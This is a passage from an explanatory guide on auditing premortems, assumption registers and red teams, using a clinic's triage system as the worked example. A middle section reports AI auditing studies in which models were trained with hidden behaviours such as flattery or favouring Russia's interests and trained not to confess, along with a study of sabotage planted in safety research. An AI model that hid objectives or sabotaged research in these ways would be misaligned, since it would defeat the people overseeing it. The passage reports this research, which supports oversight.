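But OpenAI's decision followed alignment tests, which measured how a finished model behaved, so the decision doesn't show that a premortem, a register or any other assumption exercise worked. To show that one did, an auditor would need an entry dated before the tests, such as "The new model will stay within its instructions at least as well as the old one", and evidence that the entry led somebody to design or run the tests.

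Most consequences are smaller. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Findings can also become permanent tests. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes testing the model against jailbreaks (ways of getting round its safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing. An auditor can check this quickly by choosing an old finding and asking to see the test that now covers it.

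Counting the consequences of a team's findings doesn't measure what the team missed. A team that finds two of 40 false assumptions and fixes both will have a perfect record by this count, even though it missed the other 38.

### Planting faults for a team to find

An organisation can measure part of what a team misses by putting false assumptions into a design document on purpose. The clinic could do this with its red team in five steps:

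1. Someone who knows the system but isn't on the red team makes a copy of the plan and plants ten false assumptions in it.
2. That person gives the auditor a sealed, dated list of them.
3. The red team examines the copy. Its members know that the clinic sometimes plants faults, but not when.
4. The auditor counts the planted assumptions that the team found, and also its false alarms, because a team that questions every sentence will find all ten.
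5. The auditor shows the team the list the same day and withdraws the copy, so that nobody builds anything from it.

The difficult part is planting an assumption that is hidden. If the planter writes "A nurse is on duty all night", the red team only has to compare the sentence with the rota. Deleting a line from the plan may work better. Suppose the original plan includes a line requiring the system to reread the whole conversation whenever a patient writes again. Without that line, the plan works only if the first message contains everything important, and this assumption isn't written anywhere in the plan.

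Mills, at IBM, proposed planting faults in software in 1972, according to Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. The results also give an estimate of how many real faults there are:

real faults ≈ real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found

If the red team finds six of the ten planted assumptions and 18 real ones, the estimated total of real ones is 18 × 10 ÷ 6 = 30, so the team has missed an estimated 12. This estimate is reliable only if the planted assumptions are as hard to find as the real ones. Musa and two co-authors objected in 1987 that planted faults are much easier to find. If the 18 real assumptions the team found are only 40 per cent of the total, there are 45 real ones, and the team has missed 27.

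In software inspection, people read code or design documents to look for defects. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that inspections catch 57 per cent of defects on average, so finding six out of ten would be a respectable result. Hidden assumptions are probably harder to catch because they may not appear on the page at all, whereas a defect often contradicts something written there.

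AI researchers run similar tests called auditing games, in which teams search a model for a flaw deliberately trained into it. In one 2025 game, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model that had been trained not to reveal it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The same teams might have scored much worse with less access, so reports of results from planted flaws should always list what each team could see.

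In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) played a larger version of the game with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since improved on. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

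How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much. The agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs, averaged across tools, when models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then received milder training against confessing. The average was 22.2 per cent when models had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the way researchers build a test model affects how easily an auditor can recover its planted bias. An organisation can therefore get a better score by planting faults in a way that makes them easier to find.

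The agent sometimes misread evidence it already had. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries given to the agent described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The clinic's auditor should similarly give credit only if the red team names the false assumption, not if it only remarks that something about the night shift seems odd.

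People can do badly at these games too. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in AI safety research for *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. Individual human auditors fully identified only 17 per cent of the flaws they encountered, and 16 of the 33 flaws were missed by every human auditor.

These rates don't carry over to a clinic's design document. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their own planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow training leaves traces. Planted faults are more useful for comparing methods. If a company randomly assigns ten teams to hold premortems and ten to brainstorm, and gives them all the same altered document, the difference between the two groups' scores is evidence of how the methods compare, even if both scores are too high.

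### Estimating what two teams missed

Capture-recapture uses only real assumptions. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then check how many in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. Eick and colleagues began applying the idea to software reviews in 1992, with defects in place of animals and inspectors in place of traps.

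Suppose the clinic asks two teams to list the load-bearing assumptions in its plan without talking to each other. One finds 24 and the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 24. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 20 must be half of the total:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of assumptions on both. Together, the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different assumptions, so they have missed about eight.

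The simple formula can be biased when the numbers are small, and it fails completely if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's version corrects for this:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 25 × 21 ÷ 13 − 1 = 39.4

The correction makes little difference here, but it lowers the estimate from 15 to 13 when one list has six assumptions, the other has five, and two appear on both.

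Neither figure is precise. The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is about 4.6 in this example, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 32, the number already found, to about 48. The result also depends on which entries the person comparing the lists counts as matches. "Nurses respond to alerts" and "Someone will see an alert within five minutes" might be one assumption or two. Accepting two more pairs as matches lowers the simple estimate from 40 to about 34, and rejecting two raises it to 48. Two people should do the matching separately and compare their answers.

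#### Blind spots that both teams share

The formula assumes that every assumption is equally easy to find, and that one team's finding it doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. Two teams from the same company may both overlook 20 assumptions because everybody who works there believes them. Their lists would still contain 24 and 20 entries with 12 in common, giving an estimate of 40 when the true total is 60, and nothing in the lists could reveal the error. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test machines were offline, so a team from each would probably have left out that assumption.

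The estimate is too low even if the blind spot is only partial. Suppose the plan has 30 obvious assumptions and 30 obscure ones, and each team finds 70 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. Each team then lists 21 obvious assumptions and three obscure ones. On average, the lists share 14.7 obvious assumptions and 0.3 obscure ones, or 15 in total, and together they contain 33 different assumptions. The estimate is 24 × 24 ÷ 15 = 38.4, so the teams would think they had missed about five assumptions when they had missed 27. Both teams look more thorough than they are because nearly all the assumptions they share are obvious ones.

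The estimate can also be too high. If nurses write one list and network engineers write the other, the lists may share few entries because each group looked at its own half of the plan. With only four shared entries, the estimate would be 120, probably more than the true number. This is a safer mistake, because the clinic would waste a few days on another review instead of launching with a false sense of security.

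#### How well the method works

Eick and colleagues could not check their estimates, because nobody knew the true number of defects in the 13 review sessions they studied. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which uses the same formula on computer-checked mathematics, points this out. Eick and colleagues did ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought so. This is weak support, because inspectors who share a blind spot would find a low estimate plausible.

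Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using requirements documents with known defects, including a 17-page description of a cash machine with 29. Software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected the documents individually. Briand and colleagues combined the inspectors' lists in groups of different sizes and compared several formulas' estimates of the total number of defects with the true numbers. The estimates were usually too low. No formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and even the best one for three was typically off by more than 27 per cent. With four or five inspectors, formulas that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5 to 16 per cent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults,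 and proposed a correction based on experience.

El Emam and Laitenberger were more favourable to using only two inspectors. In their simulations, using Chapman's formula to decide whether to inspect a document again led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. The two results are compatible, because an estimate can be inaccurate and still lead to the right decision about a second inspection. But simulations don't reflect the beliefs that inspectors share with their employer unless someone programs those beliefs in.

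The silent writing in a premortem can give a team more than two lists with almost no extra work. With six participants, the clinic has six lists and can use a formula suited to several inspectors. The group should include at least one outsider, such as a patient or a nurse from another clinic. The clinic should treat the resulting estimate of missed assumptions as a rough minimum. It should keep looking if it has probably missed eight, and even an estimate of zero would not be a good reason to stop.

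Organisations may also ignore evidence that a second inspection is needed. El Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half the respondents had never reinspected anything, and a report that AT&T skipped second inspections even where its own data supported doing them.

### Checking the register after an incident

An incident gives the most direct evidence, because it reveals a false assumption that nobody chose for a test. Suppose a patient with chest pain waits all night because the clinic's system judged an earlier, milder message to be non-urgent. The investigator should write down the assumption that failed, "A patient's first message shows how urgent the case is", before opening the register, because someone who reads the register first may interpret a vague entry as a match. The investigator also needs the version of the register from the day before the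 incident, since somebody may have added the assumption afterwards.

| What the register shows | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|
| No such assumption | The exercises missed it, or someone knew about it and didn't say so |
| The assumption, with a low score | The team misjudged its importance or its chance of failing |
| A high score but no test | Nobody had the time, the money or the authority to run one |
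| A test that the assumption passed | The test didn't resemble real use |
| A warning sign that had already appeared | The owner had left or had stopped looking |
| A signed decision to accept the risk | Perhaps nothing, if the decision was reasonable at the time |

The remedy depends on the row. If the assumption was missing from the register, the clinic might invite different people to its next premortem. If it had been on the register for six months with a high score and no test, another premortem would only add to a list that nobody acts on. The investigator should ask the owner why nothing happened and look for the same cause elsewhere in the register, since an owner who had no budget for one test may have had none for the other five.

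Judging a register by incidents alone can make a good one look bad. If a team tests its listed assumptions and fixes the false ones, those assumptions won't cause incidents, so most incidents will come from assumptions it never listed. Suppose the clinic used its register to find and fix 18 false assumptions, then had three incidents, each caused by a different assumption that wasn't on it. The register would score zero out of three on incidents alone, but 18 out of 21 if every assumption that turned out to be false were counted.

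Three incidents are also too few to prove much. Even a register that lists half of the assumptions that later cause incidents has a one in eight chance of listing none of the three. The clinic can learn faster by including near misses, such as an alert that a nurse noticed by luck. It can also use other organisations' incidents, much as Anthropic searched its own transcripts after OpenAI disclosed an escape. For each published incident, the clinic can check whether its own system relies on the assumption that failed and whether its register lists that assumption.

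### How teams can game these measures

A team that knows how it will be judged may try to raise its score instead of looking for its hidden assumptions. Briand and colleagues write that requiring inspectors to find a minimum number of defects can tempt them to find only "a passing number of defects" whatever the quality of the document.

Padding the register with trivial entries is the simplest trick, and it can distort both the count and the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose both of the clinic's teams copy the same ten entries from a template, such as "The building will have electricity", and learn nothing about the plan by doing so. Their lists grow to 34 and 30, with 22 entries in common, and the estimated total becomes 34 × 30 ÷ 22, or about 46. The teams now have 42 different entries, so they seem to have found 91 per cent of the assumptions instead of 80 per cent.

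Sharing lists has a similar effect. If the second team copies five more of the first team's assumptions, it has 25 entries, 17 of them shared, and the estimated total drops to about 35. The teams have still found 32 assumptions, but they now appear to have missed three instead of eight. The auditor should collect each list before the teams meet, and someone outside both teams should remove any assumption that wouldn't change the decision if it were false.

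A project manager can also inflate the share of findings that led to action. They can save up changes the team had already planned and present them as findings from the premortem, or answer a serious objection with a cosmetic change. The dates on the tickets can help the auditor see whether a change was planned before the premortem. To detect a cosmetic change, the auditor can ask whether the original objection would still apply to the new design.

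Planted faults can make the red team look better than it is if a manager picks someone who plants easy ones, or if the team learns the planter's habits. If every planted fault is an assumption about the night shift, the team will soon read the night-shift page first. The clinic should therefore change who plants the faults and have an outsider judge how difficult they are before the team sees the document.

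Entries broad enough to cover any incident can undermine an incident review. "The system may behave unexpectedly" will match every incident at the clinic, so it should count only if it named a test that could have caught the incident under review. Managers can also avoid a review by calling an incident "minor", which is a good reason to let someone outside the project decide what counts as an incident.

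Using several measures together makes cheating harder. If the refund shop's reviewer adds 20 trivial objections to the original 40 and the shop ignores them, the share that led to action falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent. The shop could hide the drop by making 20 trivial changes too, but that would take a lot of pointless work, and anyone who read a few of the tickets would notice.
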